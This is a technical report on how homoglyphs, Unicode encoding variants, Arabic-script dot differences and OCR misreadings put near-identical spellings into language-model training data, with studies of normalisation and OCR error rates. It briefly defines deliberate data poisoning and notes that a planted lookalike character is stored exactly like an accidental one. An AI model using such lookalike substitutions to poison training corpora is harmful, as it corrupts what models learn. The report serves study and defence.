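# Near-identical spellings as a source of accidental errors and deliberate poisoning in training data

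## What near-identical spellings are and how computers store them

Near-identical spellings are pieces of text that a reader can mistake for one another but that a computer stores as different strings. For example, "paypal" looks the same on most screens whether it is written with the Latin letter a or the Cyrillic letter а. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the main international system for encoding text, uses this pair as an illustration in its technical standard *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) noted that the Persian words روبشی ("scanning", as in a scanning electron microscope) and رویشی ("vegetative") differ by a single dot. They think this similarity helped put the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" into print.

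Both versions of "paypal" are the same name to a reader and differ only in how computers store them, whereas the Persian spellings are two ordinary words with unrelated meanings. Both kinds of difference occur in the text used to train language models, some by accident, and someone could also put them there on purpose.

### Code points, glyphs and fonts

A computer stores text as numbers. Unicode assigns each character a number called a code point, usually written as "U+" followed by a hexadecimal figure. Latin a is U+0061, for example, and Cyrillic а is U+0430. A character in this sense is an abstract unit of writing. The shape that appears on the screen or on paper is called a glyph, and the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* defines a font as a collection of glyphs for depicting characters. The Consortium's *General Structure* sets out the principle that Unicode encodes characters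 and leaves their shapes to font makers.

Characters and glyphs do not always correspond one to one. The letters f and i can appear as two glyphs or as one joined glyph, depending on the font. The italic form of Cyrillic п customarily has different shapes in Russia and Serbia, but both have the same code point, U+043F. Fonts for Nastaliq, the sloping style of Arabic script usually used for Urdu, may contain many thousands of glyphs for what the Unicode Consortium counts as a few dozen letters. What a reader thinks of as one character may also be several code points in a row.

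In the simplest case, a program checks whether two words are the same by comparing their numeric code points in order, regardless of font. By this test, "Paypal" with Cyrillic letters is as different from the ordinary spelling as "peypel" would be. People see only the glyphs, and the Unicode Consortium notes that they may find it very hard to tell apart character sequences that a machine distinguishes without difficulty.

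### Three kinds of near-identity

**Homoglyphs across scripts.** A homoglyph is a character that looks the same as another character. Unicode gives letters of different scripts separate code points even where they agree in sound, meaning and appearance, so Latin, Greek and Cyrillic supply many such pairs. In *Visually Misleading Characters in the Arabic URL*, Milo (2014) counted the ways to write the domain ending ".com". Two code points look like c (Latin and Cyrillic), three look like o (Latin, Cyrillic and Greek) and one looks like m, which makes 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 spellings that a reader cannot tell apart. A lookalike word can also use a single script, as in ѕсоре, which looks like the English word "scope" but consists entirely of Cyrillic letters.

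**Several encodings of one letter.** Unicode can encode the same letter in more than one way within a single script. A German ä can be one code point, U+00E4, or the letter a followed by a separate code point for the two dots, U+0308. The Croatian word for "summer", ljeto, normally takes five code points, but it takes four if the pair lj is written with its own single character, U+01C9. The Arabic script has more of these duplicates. Milo attributes them to regional ways of drawing a letter, which became separate letters in Unicode.

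**Some distinct letters differ only slightly.** A writing system treats two letters as different when exchanging one for the other can change the word. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "big" and "dig", which show that b and d are separate units of English writing, whereas an upright a and an italic a are not, since no two words differ only in that. The letters b and d are easy enough to tell apart, but Russian и and й differ only by the small curved mark on й, which distinguishes мой ("my", with a masculine noun) from мои ("my", with a plural).

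In many fonts, r and n set close together look like m, so only a small gap distinguishes "modern" from "modem". The lowercase letter l and the digit 1 are often both little more than a vertical stroke. A character or string that readers can mistake for another is called "confusable". The term is broader than "homoglyph", since rn and m are confusable without looking exactly alike. Unicode's test for confusability reduces each string to an internal form called a skeleton, in which the digit 1 counts as l.

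The same letter can produce more than one kind of near-identical spelling. Russian й differs from и by a small mark, and it can be stored either as a single code point or as и plus a separate code point for the mark.

### Letters and dots in the Arabic script

The Arabic script serves Persian, Urdu, Uyghur and many other languages besides Arabic. It runs from right to left and is cursive in print as well as in handwriting, so most letters join their neighbours and change shape. A letter that can join on both sides has four forms, for standing alone and for the beginning, middle and end of a joined group. Some letters, such as ر and و, connect only to the letter before them, so the next letter starts a new group. Unicode gives each letter one code point regardless of its position, and the software that displays the text picks the form.

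Some Arabic letters share a dotless base shape, called the rasm, and are told apart by their letter dots, or i'jam. Al-Shaibani and Ahmad (2024) report in *Dotless Arabic Text for Natural Language Processing* that nearly half of the 28 Arabic letters share a base shape with another letter. When they used a program to remove the dots from their text, the number of different characters fell from 31 to 19.

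The largest of these families matters most for the Persian example:

| Letter | Code point | Alone | Inside a word | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beh (b) | U+0628 | ب | ـبـ | one below |
| teh (t) | U+062A | ت | ـتـ | two above |
| theh (th) | U+062B | ث | ـثـ | three above |
| noon (n) | U+0646 | ن | ـنـ | one above |
| yeh (y) | U+064A | ي | ـيـ | two below |

Standing alone, noon has a deeper bowl than the others, and yeh has a curling tail. Milo explains that both have a shape of their own only in final position, and that everywhere else they take the same small tooth as beh. So at the beginning and in the middle of a joined group, only dots distinguish the five letters. (Persian adds a sixth, پ, with three dots below.) Rom and Bar (2021), in *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*, give examples of whole words that become identical when their dots are removed.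 Without dots, نجار, "carpenter", looks the same as بحار, "seas", and the words for "cereal" and "south" also match.

Readers once managed with far fewer dots. The earliest papyri and Qur'an manuscripts have them, but according to Milo they are used sparingly and inconsistently. Why dots became regular is disputed. Al-Shaibani and Ahmad give the usual account, that scholars wanted to help non-native speakers read. Milo thinks this explanation does not withstand scrutiny and that nobody has yet offered a better one.

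Even now a missing dot does not always mean a different letter. Egyptian writers prefer a final yeh without dots. The Persian letter ی (U+06CC) has two dots at the beginning and in the middle of a joined group, but none at the end. The word رویشی contains it twice, once with dots and once without, both stored as the same code point.

Unicode encodes every combination of base shape and letter dots as one indivisible character, so there is no code point for the dot of beh that a program could add or remove. A difference that a Persian reader sees as one dot is therefore stored as a different character, for example U+06CC instead of U+0628. European accents are handled differently, since an ä can be split into a letter and a mark. Arabic vowel signs, which ordinary writing leaves out, are also separate marks.

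### Encoding variants and real-word errors

An encoding variant looks like the same word to a reader but is stored with different code points. A real-word error produces another valid word, so a dictionary check does not catch it. The Persian word for "scanning" can illustrate both. It appears in the title of an Iranian paper on a scale insect, *ريخت‌شناسي شپشك Porphyrophora cynodontis (Archangelskaia)*, by غلامي, واحدي and colleagues (2014), where it ends with the Arabic yeh instead of the Persian one. The English version of the title, *Morphological study of Porphyrophora cynodontis (Archangelskaia)*, has "Scanning electron microscopy" at that point, which confirms the word.

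| Spelling | Meaning | Third letter | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| روبشی | scanning | ب U+0628 | ی U+06CC |
| روبشي | scanning | ب U+0628 | ي U+064A |
| رویشی | vegetative | ی U+06CC | ی U+06CC |

Each spelling has five code points, and the first row differs from each of the other two in only one, so counting differences can't show which pair is one word and which is two. The glyphs don't help much either. In many fonts, the Arabic yeh at the end of روبشي has two dots that the Persian yeh lacks, so the harmless variant may look more different than the spelling that changes the meaning. Other fonts omit the dots. Milo reports that fonts made in Iran routinely draw both letters without dots in final position.

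Telling encoding variants from real-word errors takes knowledge of the language, and so does deciding whether the spellings can be merged. To merge encoding variants, a program picks one spelling and rewrites the others to match. Changing the final ي of روبشي to ی keeps the meaning, "scanning", and removes only a trace of how somebody entered the word. Real-word errors can't be merged this way. A program that rewrote every رویشی as روبشی would correct the sentences about scanning microscopes but spoil every sentence about vegetative growth. Only context can show whether a particular رویشی is a slip, or which word the writer meant once the two share a spelling.

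Even replacing encoding variants takes some care, because whether two code points stand for the same letter depends on the language. Taking the view of a casual reader of Arabic, Milo counts 32 ways to encode مكية, the feminine form of the word for "Meccan": one code point for m, two for k, four for y and four for the ending. One of his four versions of y is U+06D0, a letter encoded for languages such as Uyghur, with its two dots one above the other. Arabic readers ignore the orientation of the dots, but replacing U+06D0 everywhere would damage Uyghur text. Another look-alike, the dotless ى (U+0649), is a common way to write final yeh in Egypt, but in standard spelling it distinguishes على, "on", from علي, the name Ali.

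Invisible characters can also change meaning. The zero width non-joiner, U+200C, has no glyph and only stops the letters on either side of it from connecting. The Unicode Consortium cites a Persian string of six letters that means "names of" when its letters join normally and "a letter" when a non-joiner follows the fourth. A program that deleted the non-joiner would change "a letter" into "names of".

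### From written text to training data

A corpus is a body of text. In this report, it is usually text that developers use to train a language model, a program that learns to predict how a text continues. People typed much of the text in a corpus, but some of it comes from optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text, such as a scanned page, into characters. OCR software works from shapes, as a reader does, but it outputs code points. If it reads rn as m or misses a dot, the file will contain a string that looks similar to the original but is different.

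Normalisation means rewriting text so that equivalent spellings become one. Unicode defines standard forms for it. NFC generally combines a letter and its mark into one code point when one exists, so both versions of ä become U+00E4, and NFD separates them. NFKC combines them too, but also removes some distinctions that Unicode keeps only for compatibility with older systems, such as the one between the single character for lj in ljeto and the two letters l and j. None of these forms turns a Cyrillic а into a Latin one or an Arabic yeh into a Persian one, because Unicode does not define those characters as equivalent.

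Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. The list for the Arabic model that Rom and Bar used has 30,000 entries. A language model receives only these numbers, not the glyphs, so two spellings that look identical on a screen can reach it as different sequences.

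Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in training data to change what a model learns. It differs from an accident in intent, which the stored characters don't show. A Cyrillic а is stored as U+0430 whether somebody typed it by mistake with the wrong keyboard switched on or an attacker chose it.

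## How typing puts several encodings of one word into a corpus

A typist can produce an encoding variant without pressing a wrong key. The main example in Milo's 2014 report for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, is مكية, the feminine form of "Meccan". An Arabic keyboard layout produces the code points U+0643 for k and U+064A for y, while a Persian layout produces U+06A9 and U+06CC. The two versions of each letter look the same in the middle of a word, so typists using either layout see the word they meant to write and have no reason to correct it.

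A web page stores text as code points, and the reader's device supplies the font. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, copies the code points unchanged. If the word was typed on an Arabic keyboard for one site and on a Persian keyboard for another, the corpus will contain two different strings, and a program that counts words will treat them as two words.

Milo was concerned with domain names, where different encodings cause problems for users. Somebody who copies a web address from paper on a regional keyboard may be unable to type the intended code points, and won't know why. (ICANN now handles such letters with variant sets, groups of characters that its rules treat as versions of one another.) In running text, the different encodings don't cause such failures, so they remain.

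### Thirty-two encodings of one word

The table lists the code points behind Milo's 32 encodings of مكية:

| Letter | Code points | Number |
|---|---|---|
| m | U+0645 | 1 |
| k | U+0643 (Arabic kaf), U+06A9 (keheh, the Persian and Urdu kaf) | 2 |
| y | U+064A (Arabic yeh), U+06CC (Persian yeh), U+06D0 (a Uyghur vowel), U+067B (a Sindhi consonant) | 4 |
| ending | U+0629 (teh marbuta), U+06C3 (its Urdu version), U+06D5 (a Uyghur and Kurdish vowel), U+0647 (heh) | 4 |

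Any choice in one row can go with any choice in the others, which gives 1 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 strings. They don't all look exactly alike, because two of the letters for y have their dots one above the other and two of the endings have no dots. Milo's casual reader ignores these differences. A stricter reader, who wanted the dots side by side and a dotted ending of the usual Arabic shape, would accept only the four strings made from the two kafs and the first two yehs. But those are the letters that ordinary Arabic and Persian keyboards produce.

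Milo traces much of the duplication to regional styles of writing. Printed Arabic normally uses the naskh style, in which the ending of مكية rises and a final kaf contains a miniature kaf. In nastaliq, the preferred style in Iran and South Asia, the ending always descends and kaf always has a slanted stroke. Unicode gained U+06A9 and U+06C3 to let people give naskh text an Iranian look. Milo thinks a change of font should have produced the descending ending. In a nastaliq font the extra characters make no difference, because the style has only one shape for each letter.

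Fonts hide other differences too. According to Milo, Arab-made fonts for the Qur'an draw a final Arabic yeh without dots, as Iranian fonts do. The fonts in browser address bars have to fit into a narrow strip, which makes small marks hard to see. At that size, خ (U+062E), with a dot above, is hard to tell from ځ (U+0681), with a small hamza above. These are different letters, so swapping them can change a word.

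Some people choose unusual letters on purpose. Milo found names such as Angelina and Muhammad written in Arabic messages with "cool" letters from other languages, which add decorative dots and marks to the familiar base shapes. He compares this to "häagen dażš". Readers who don't know the other languages ignore the additions and can still read the name, although its code points may be almost entirely different from those of the usual spelling.

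Another cause is that Unicode sometimes lacks a letter that people need. *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script* (Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Torwali, a language of northern Pakistan. Unicode added its missing letter, U+0772, two years after it was proposed in 2006. Until the right letter is added, keyboards and font converters for such languages often substitute a similar existing one, and they take time to adopt the new letter afterward.

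### Yeh, kaf, heh, digits and the non-joiner

Yeh is the most complicated case. The Persian yeh (U+06CC) looks like the Arabic yeh (U+064A) inside a word and like the dotless alef maksura (U+0649) at the end of one. Uyghur uses U+0649 for the vowel i and U+064A for the consonant y.

Yeh can also carry a hamza, the sign for a glottal stop. Doctor and colleagues list six encodings of رئيس, "leader", which differ only in the second and third letters:

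| Second letter, with hamza | Third letter | Looks like the standard spelling | NFC corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+0626 | U+064A | is the standard spelling | not needed |
| U+064A + U+0654 | U+064A | yes | yes |
| U+0649 + U+0654 | U+064A | yes | no |
| U+0626 | U+06CC | yes | no |
| U+06CC + U+0654 | U+064A | no, extra dots | no |
| U+06CC + U+0654 | U+06CC | no, extra dots | no |

NFC, the Unicode form that joins letters to their marks, helps only with the second row. For the rest, Doctor and colleagues wrote a normaliser with two kinds of rules. "Visual" rules leave a word's appearance unchanged. "Reading" rules may alter it, for example by adding or removing dots, to match a language's standard spelling. One such rule changes the Arabic yeh to the Persian one for Persian, Urdu, Punjabi, Kashmiri and Sorani Kurdish, and another does the reverse for Uyghur, Sindhi and Malay.

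The two kafs look the same except at the end of a joined group, so for Urdu the normaliser's visual rules replace the Arabic kaf only when it is not final. A mismatch between the two can spoil data without causing an error message. For *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan*, Baktash, Dawodi and Ahmadi (2026) collected 737 survey answers in Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan. Respondents described a stressful experience and ticked the labels that applied, such as anxiety or the closure of schools. A program then searched the answers for the text of each label. Because it treated the Arabic and Persian forms of kaf and yeh as different letters, it recorded six labels as zero for every respondent, including school closure, which 442 answers contained. The team normalised the letters and derived all the labels again.

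With heh, an encoding variant can be hard to tell from a real-word error. U+0629 and U+06C3 are the same ending drawn in two styles, and a program can merge them safely in Arabic text. The dotless heh (U+0647) is a different letter. People often type it in place of the dotted ending in casual writing, but it can also mean "his", so كتابة is "writing" and كتابه is "his book". Merging the dotless heh with the dotted ending corrects the casual spellings but also makes these two words identical.

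Arabic script has two sets of digits besides the European 0–9. Arabic uses U+0660 to U+0669, while Persian and Urdu use U+06F0 to U+06F9. Only 4, 5 and 6 normally look different in Arabic and Persian, so ١٢٣ and ۱۲۳ both read as 123. A digit can also be part of a word. In Jawi, the Arabic script for Malay, a 2 after a noun marks a plural formed by repeating the noun, and the 2 looks the same in both sets. Converting Arabic digits to 0–9 can avoid such duplicates in numbers, and *AraToken* (Kashirskiy, Lipinski and Makarov, 2025) does this for an Arabic tokenizer.

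Adding a zero width non-joiner (U+200C) can turn one word into another. The Unicode Consortium gives the Persian example of نامهای, which means "names of", and نامه‌ای, which has a non-joiner and means "a letter". After ر or و, which never connect to the next letter, a non-joiner usually makes no visible difference, so adding one there can produce a second encoding of the same word.

Persian needs the non-joiner for common words such as می‌خواهم, "I want". According to *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025), informal writers often drop it or type a space instead, which adds the spellings میخواهم and می خواهم. *H-Net++* (2025), a study of Persian language modelling, describes 2.32 million mostly formal documents, of which 89.2% contain at least one non-joiner, compared with 38% of the survey answers that Baktash and colleagues collected. Part of the gap is due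 to length, because the documents average 666 tokens, while the median answer has 96 characters and far fewer places for a non-joiner.

### Spelling habits and borrowed keyboards

Arabic writers also mix up letters for reasons unrelated to keyboards. Abandah, Suyyagh and Khedher (2022), in *Correcting Arabic Soft Spelling Mistakes using BiLSTM-based Machine Learning*, call confusions between variants of a letter "soft" mistakes. The variants often sound alike and follow difficult rules. Many of the mistakes involve the hamza, which can sit on an alef, a waw or a yeh, or stand alone, depending on the surrounding vowels. People write قرأة for قراءة, "reading", for example. At the beginning of a word, they confuse the bare alef (ا) with the forms that carry a hamza (أ and إ). They also leave the dots off the final letter of مكتبة, "library", or write a final yeh as alef maksura.

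Abandah and colleagues cite an earlier study by Al-Ameri of people attending teacher-training institutes. It reports a frequency of 73% for mistakenly writing a middle hamza on alef and about 70% for confusing alef with alef maksura in either direction. These are presumably shares of participants, since the figures for the various mistakes add up to far more than 100%. Mistakes that so many trainee or practising teachers make must also be common in text from the general public.

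In a soft mistake, unlike a keyboard variant, the writer picked the wrong letter, and a careful reader can usually see the error. But both can produce the same stored characters. For example, a final U+0649 where standard spelling has yeh could be a soft mistake or the normal Egyptian way of writing the word.

Context often shows which letter is right. Abandah and colleagues inserted random mistakes into correct text and used it to train a neural network that reads a sentence character by character in both directions. Their best version corrected 96.4% of the inserted mistakes. On a test set of real mistakes, 1.28% of all characters were still wrong after correction. That figure is harder to judge because most characters in such a text are right to begin with.

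Writing one language with the letters of another causes much larger changes. *Script Normalization for Unconventional Writing of Under-Resourced Languages in Bilingual Communities* (Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos, 2023) covers eight languages, including Sorani Kurdish, Sindhi and Kashmiri, whose speakers often use the Arabic, Persian or Urdu script instead of their own. Writers have to replace the letters that script lacks, often with several candidates for each. The result no longer looks like the standard spelling, and merging look-alike letters won't restore it.

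Real examples were scarce, so Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos made artificial ones by replacing between 20% and 100% of the letters that could change. fastText, a widely used language identification program, scored 0.69 out of 1 on the clean sentences and 0.37 when all of those letters were replaced. A corpus builder who sorts web pages by language with such a tool would assign many of these texts to the wrong language or discard them.

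Translation into English also got worse, but by varying amounts. It was measured with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human one. Sorani in Arabic letters scored 4.7, which rose to 24.5 after a model trained on the artificial examples restored the spelling. In Persian letters, which are closer to the Kurdish ones, Sorani's score rose from 17.3 to 26.3. Kashmiri in Urdu letters scored almost as high as clean text (27.9 against 28.4), and the restoring model made its translations worse.

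These experiments probably exaggerate the damage in everyday text, since few people would replace every possible letter at random. But real writing can be just as far from the standard. When 100 Sorani sentences from social media were compared with native speakers' corrections, the BLEU score was 1.2 for those with Persian letters and 0.4 for those with Arabic ones. The model raised these scores to 20.1 and 12.7, but much of the text was still wrong.

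Other languages have the same problem. For instance, ş becomes s when people type Turkish on an English keyboard. In *TokSuite* (2025), Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues compared 14 small language models that differ only in their tokenizers. In languages other than English, the models lost on average 31% of their accuracy on simple questions when the input was typed on a foreign keyboard or transcribed into Latin letters.

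### How common the variants are and what merging them changes

Encoding variants persist even though software has improved. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) still lists mixed Arabic and Persian forms of kaf and yeh among the problems of Persian corpora. Doctor and colleagues made the broadest count by running their normaliser on Wikipedia in eight languages. They then built simple language models, with and without normalisation, that predict the next word from the few words before it. The last column shows how much normalisation reduced prediction error, in bits per word, for models of five-word sequences.

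| Language | Lines changed | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| Uyghur | 3.26% | 0.37% |
| South Azerbaijani | 3.67% | 0.36% |
| Sorani Kurdish | 5.05% | 0.50% |
| Punjabi | 13.51% | 0.23% |
| Kashmiri | 16.22% | none (−0.17%, not significant) |
| Sindhi | 68.96% | 1.32% |
| Malay (Jawi) | 71.0% | 3.48% |

The middle column counts a line if any rule changed it, including the reading rules, so it doesn't measure look-alike letters alone. Urdu scores low partly because the normaliser had few rules for it. The last column is more reliable. Doctor and colleagues repeated each comparison on 100 random splits of the data. They kept every line that normalisation would change for training and tested only on the other lines, so both models were tested on identical text. Merging variants helped the models predict this text even though it had needed no correction.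 The improvement was very small for most languages, and the Kashmiri corpus was too small to show an effect.

Normalising the text improved translation into English most for Kurdish, from 10.7 to 15.6 BLEU. Sindhi, Urdu and Uyghur each gained less than half a point, and of these only the Urdu gain in BLEU was significant, in one of two tests. A single model trained on all four languages did better on each with normalised text, by 1.0 to 5.5 points.

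The Kurdish result calls for some caution because only 329 of the 2,000 Kurdish test sentences are in Arabic script, and the rules hardly apply to the rest. Either the gains on those 329 were very large or part of the difference arose by chance in training. The significance tests can't rule out the second possibility, because they resample the test sentences without repeating the training. The smaller but consistent gains of the joint model are better evidence that merging helps.

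Some apparent translation errors are only differences in spelling. *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system that translates English dialogue into the Arabic dialects of 13 countries. When the scoring program ignored vowel signs and merged the forms of alef, the forms of yeh, and the dotted and dotless endings, the same translations scored an average of 1.56 points higher on a variant of BLEU. The gains ranged from 0.64 points for Morocco to 2.68 for Saudi Arabia.

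Developers of large models also normalise their training text. For *Jais 2*, an Arabic and English model with up to 70 billion parameters, the Jais Team (2026) added normalisation steps when preparing the Arabic data, partly to avoid spreading the same content over many rare tokens. Kashirskiy and colleagues found that their normalisation rules reduced the average number of tokens per Arabic word from 1.311 to 1.199.

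Merging loses information when it goes beyond encoding variants to letters that careful Arabic spelling distinguishes. Kashirskiy and colleagues adapted a small language model to Arabic twice, once with all forms of alef merged and once with them kept apart. The version that kept them apart had the lower prediction error, 2.43 against 3.03. They suggest that the position of the hamza helps to identify a word. However, the two versions split text into different tokens, so their errors per token are not strictly comparable.

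*What the Query Remembers* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a test on classical poetry. Three models searched for verses that matched a query, first with only vowel signs and decorative stretching removed, then with the forms of alef, yeh and teh marbuta merged as well. The second step, which also deleted any non-Arabic characters, made all three less likely to include the right verse in their first five results. The share of searches that included it fell from 52.3% to 43.4% for one model but only from 48.8% to 46.9% for another. That second model also ranked the right verse first more often after merging, in 31.8% of searches instead of 25.6%.

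## How text recognition turns one word into another

Optical character recognition (OCR) often produces real-word errors, because a missing or misread dot turns one letter into another, whereas typing on different keyboards mostly produces encoding variants. In the Persian phrase میکروسکوپ الکترونی روبشی, "scanning electron microscope", a second dot under the third letter of the last word changes روبشی, "scanning", to رویشی, "vegetative".

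### From page image to text

OCR software usually begins by cleaning up the image. Many programs binarise it, turning each pixel black or white depending on how dark it is. A faint dot can turn white and disappear, and a grey speck can become a new black dot. Another common step removes small isolated spots as noise, which can include the dots on letters. The Arabic words خال, "maternal uncle", and حال, "condition", differ by only one dot.

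Sometimes the dots are already damaged in the scan. *Persian Pixel* (2026), which describes a dataset of artificial Persian page images, lists blur, spreading ink and sensor noise as common causes of lost or merged dots. If the two dots of رویشی merge, the word becomes روبشی, and a spot beside the single dot of روبشی turns it into رویشی.

In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?*, Farazi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of image clean-up on 1,334 lines from Muharaf, a collection of historical Arabic manuscripts. To read the lines, they used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. It got roughly 70.4% of the characters wrong on the original images, 72.8% after binarisation and 72.4% after noise removal. Only sharpening helped, reducing the figure to 67.2%. Farazi and colleagues suspect that the other steps damage dots and thin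 strokes, but they didn't count dots, and a difference of two points means little when most characters are wrong.

Next, the software looks for columns, tables and pictures and decides what order to read them in. If it misses the gap between two columns, it reads straight across. Say the left column contains "We kept the seeds in / cold water for a week" and the right column "light from the lamp / damaged the old paper". The output will be "We kept the seeds in light from the lamp cold water for a week damaged the old paper". Every word is correct, but the seeds now appear to have been kept in light. A merged column probably also produced the first "vegetative electron microscopy". *KITAB-Bench* (Heakl, Sohail and colleagues, 2025) compared three programs that find such regions on Arabic pages. The best one overall found about 73% of the regions, and about 63% of those it marked were right.

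The software then cuts each column into lines. A misplaced cut can remove a dot or leave it in the neighbouring line, where it may end up next to another letter. The risk is greatest in handwriting. Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework…*, found that the rectangles around neighbouring lines of Persian handwriting overlap substantially, so a straight cut between lines would go through some letters.

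Many current programs divide each line of text into narrow vertical slices instead of separating joined letters. For each slice, a neural network gives a probability to every letter and to a "blank", which means that no new letter starts there. The program picks the most likely symbol for each slice, merges repeats and then deletes the blanks. For example, b, b, blank, o, blank, o, k becomes "book", and the blank between the two o's keeps them from merging.

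With this method, called connectionist temporal classification, people don't have to mark where each letter begins and ends in the training images. During training, the network adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that lead to the correct text. For example, if there are two slices and the network assigns 0.6 to the letter a and 0.4 to the blank in each, the text "a" can come from a-a, a-blank or blank-a, so its probability is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84.

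The network also has to learn which dot belongs to which letter, because writers often put dots a little too far to one side, where they can seem to belong to a neighbouring letter. The Arabic words بنت, "girl", and نبت, "plant", have the same base shape and the same dots in a different order. Reading from the right, "girl" has a dot below and then one above, and "plant" has the dot above first. If the network swaps these two dots, it reads "girl" as "plant".

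Finally, many recognisers use a language model to choose between possible readings. The language model can be a separate program that ranks the candidates by how likely they are as text. Al-azzawi and colleagues cite an Urdu handwriting recogniser that got 7.35% of characters wrong without a language model and 5.49% with one. A vision-language model does everything in one network, generating each token based on both the image and the text so far.

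### Measuring the errors

A confusion matrix shows which characters a recogniser mistakes for which. Each row stands for a true character and each column for the character in the output. Here is an invented example with 100 instances of each of three Persian letters in the middle of words:

| True letter | Read as ب | Read as پ | Read as ی |
|---|---|---|---|
| ب (one dot below) | 94 | 2 | 4 |
| پ (three dots below) | 3 | 95 | 2 |
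| ی (two dots below) | 5 | 1 | 94 |

The 4 in the first row counts the kind of mistake that turns "scanning" into "vegetative". The matrix counts letters separately from the words they belong to, so it can't show whether a mistake produced another word or a meaningless string.

The character error rate (CER) is the smallest number of character replacements, deletions and insertions needed to turn the output into the correct text, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is calculated the same way with whole words. Both can exceed 100% if the output contains a lot of extra text.

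A low character error rate (CER) can go with a high word error rate (WER). The Persian phrase for "scanning electron microscope" has 24 characters, including two spaces. If one dot is wrong, the CER is 1/24, or 4.2%, but one of the three words is wrong, so the WER is 33%. On a page of 200 words and 1,200 characters, 36 wrong letters make a CER of 3%. The WER is 18% if those letters are in 36 different words, but 4.5% if they are all in nine words.

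Neither rate measures how easy an error is to notice. Reading روبشی as روپشی, which isn't a Persian word, counts the same as reading it as رویشی, but a spell checker can flag only the first mistake.

### Why the wrong words look right

A language model makes the second kind of mistake more likely. Suppose a smudge under the third letter of روبشی ("scanning") looks most like three dots. From the shape alone, a recogniser might give روپشی, which is meaningless, a probability of 50%, with 30% for رویشی ("vegetative") and 20% for روبشی. Without a language model, it would output the meaningless string. A language model would rate that string as nearly impossible, and in an article about plants it might rate "vegetative" as nine times as likely as "scanning". Multiplying the shape probabilities by these ratings gives 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for "vegetative" and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for "scanning". The recogniser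 would then give "vegetative" a probability of 93% and output it.

In a sentence about electron microscopes, a good language model would favour "scanning" and correct the error. So language models help most where the text is predictable. When they introduce an error, though, the wrong word tends to fit the sentence.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, measured this on about 3,200 lines from 15 Arabic books printed in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They compared five vision-language models with two traditional recognisers: Kraken, trained on similar books, and Tesseract, a widely used open-source program. All seven received lines already cut out, so the results don't include layout errors. Before scoring, the researchers merged the variants of kaf and yeh so that encoding differences wouldn't count as mistakes.

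In the table, "real words" is the share of misread words that became another word in a list of 31,243 Arabic words. The last two columns are calculated from the error shares and totals that Karamolegkou and colleagues report.

| Recogniser | Median CER | Median WER | Real words | Real-word errors per 1,000 words | Dot errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 3.1% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23 | 23 |
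| Tesseract | 24.6% | 77.8% | 34.3% | 112 | 18 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 15.4% | 57.1% | 40.6% | 113 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 20.8% | 66.7% | 44.1% | 147 | 17 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.6% | 60.0% | 40.3% | 132 | 20 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 10.5% | 43.8% | 50.4% | 111 | 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.3% | 44.4% | 49.9% | 115 | 14 |

The five vision-language models (the last five rows) produced real words in 44.5% of their misreadings, about twice the share for Kraken. The order stayed the same on 946 words that every system misread, so differences in which words each system found hard don't fully explain it. The true shares may be higher, since a list of 31,243 words leaves out many forms of Arabic words.

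However, Tesseract left about as many real-word errors per 1,000 words as most of the vision-language models, because it made more mistakes overall. About two thirds of Tesseract's misread words weren't in the list, compared with half of olmOCR's, so a check for unknown words would find a larger share of Tesseract's errors. Kraken made few real-word errors mainly because it is accurate on this kind of book.

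In a second experiment, Karamolegkou and colleagues scrambled the letters in Arabic text, rendered it as page images and tested how accurately the recognisers transcribed it. The median character error rate rose by 2.5 points for Kraken and 5.7 for Tesseract, but by 10.6 to 26.2 points for the vision-language models. Shuffling whole words made little difference. This suggests that the vision-language models rely on how words are usually spelled and "repair" strings that don't fit. The researchers point out that these models may also simply be worse at reading unfamiliar sequences of letters.

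Numbers are a particular problem because a wrong number looks as normal as the right one. *Does a Modern-Handwriting Warm-Up Help Historical Arabic OCR?* (2026) examines one recogniser's transcriptions of six manuscript lines. All six were fluent Arabic, but in the two lines that contained dates, the digits were plausible but wrong. Six lines are too few to show how common this is.

Some failures of vision-language models are much easier to notice. In *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026), the system dots.ocr failed on 7.0% of 314 pages. Its most frequent failure, on 4.1% of the pages, was repeating the same text over and over.

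### Dot errors and similar letters

Few studies count dot errors separately. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that they made up 11.2% of Kraken's errors but only 2.1% to 3.3% of the vision-language models' errors. These shares exaggerate the difference, because Kraken made far fewer errors of other kinds. Per 1,000 words, Kraken made 23 dot errors and the vision-language models made between 13 and 22. The study put each error in only one category, so it probably counted a word with a wrong dot and other damage as another kind of error. That would hide more dot errors in the output of the less accurate systems. The published figures also don't show how many dot errors produced another valid word.

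In *Performance Gap Analysis between Latin and Arabic Scripts HTR* (2026), Al-azzawi, Barney and Liwicki trained the same type of handwriting recognition network on nine datasets and categorized its errors on four of them. Confusions between similar letters made up 29.4% and 29.7% of the wrong letters in two Arabic datasets, 24.7% in a German one and 15.4% in an English one. The count combines letters that differ in their dots with other letters that have similar shapes, so the effect of the dots alone isn't known.

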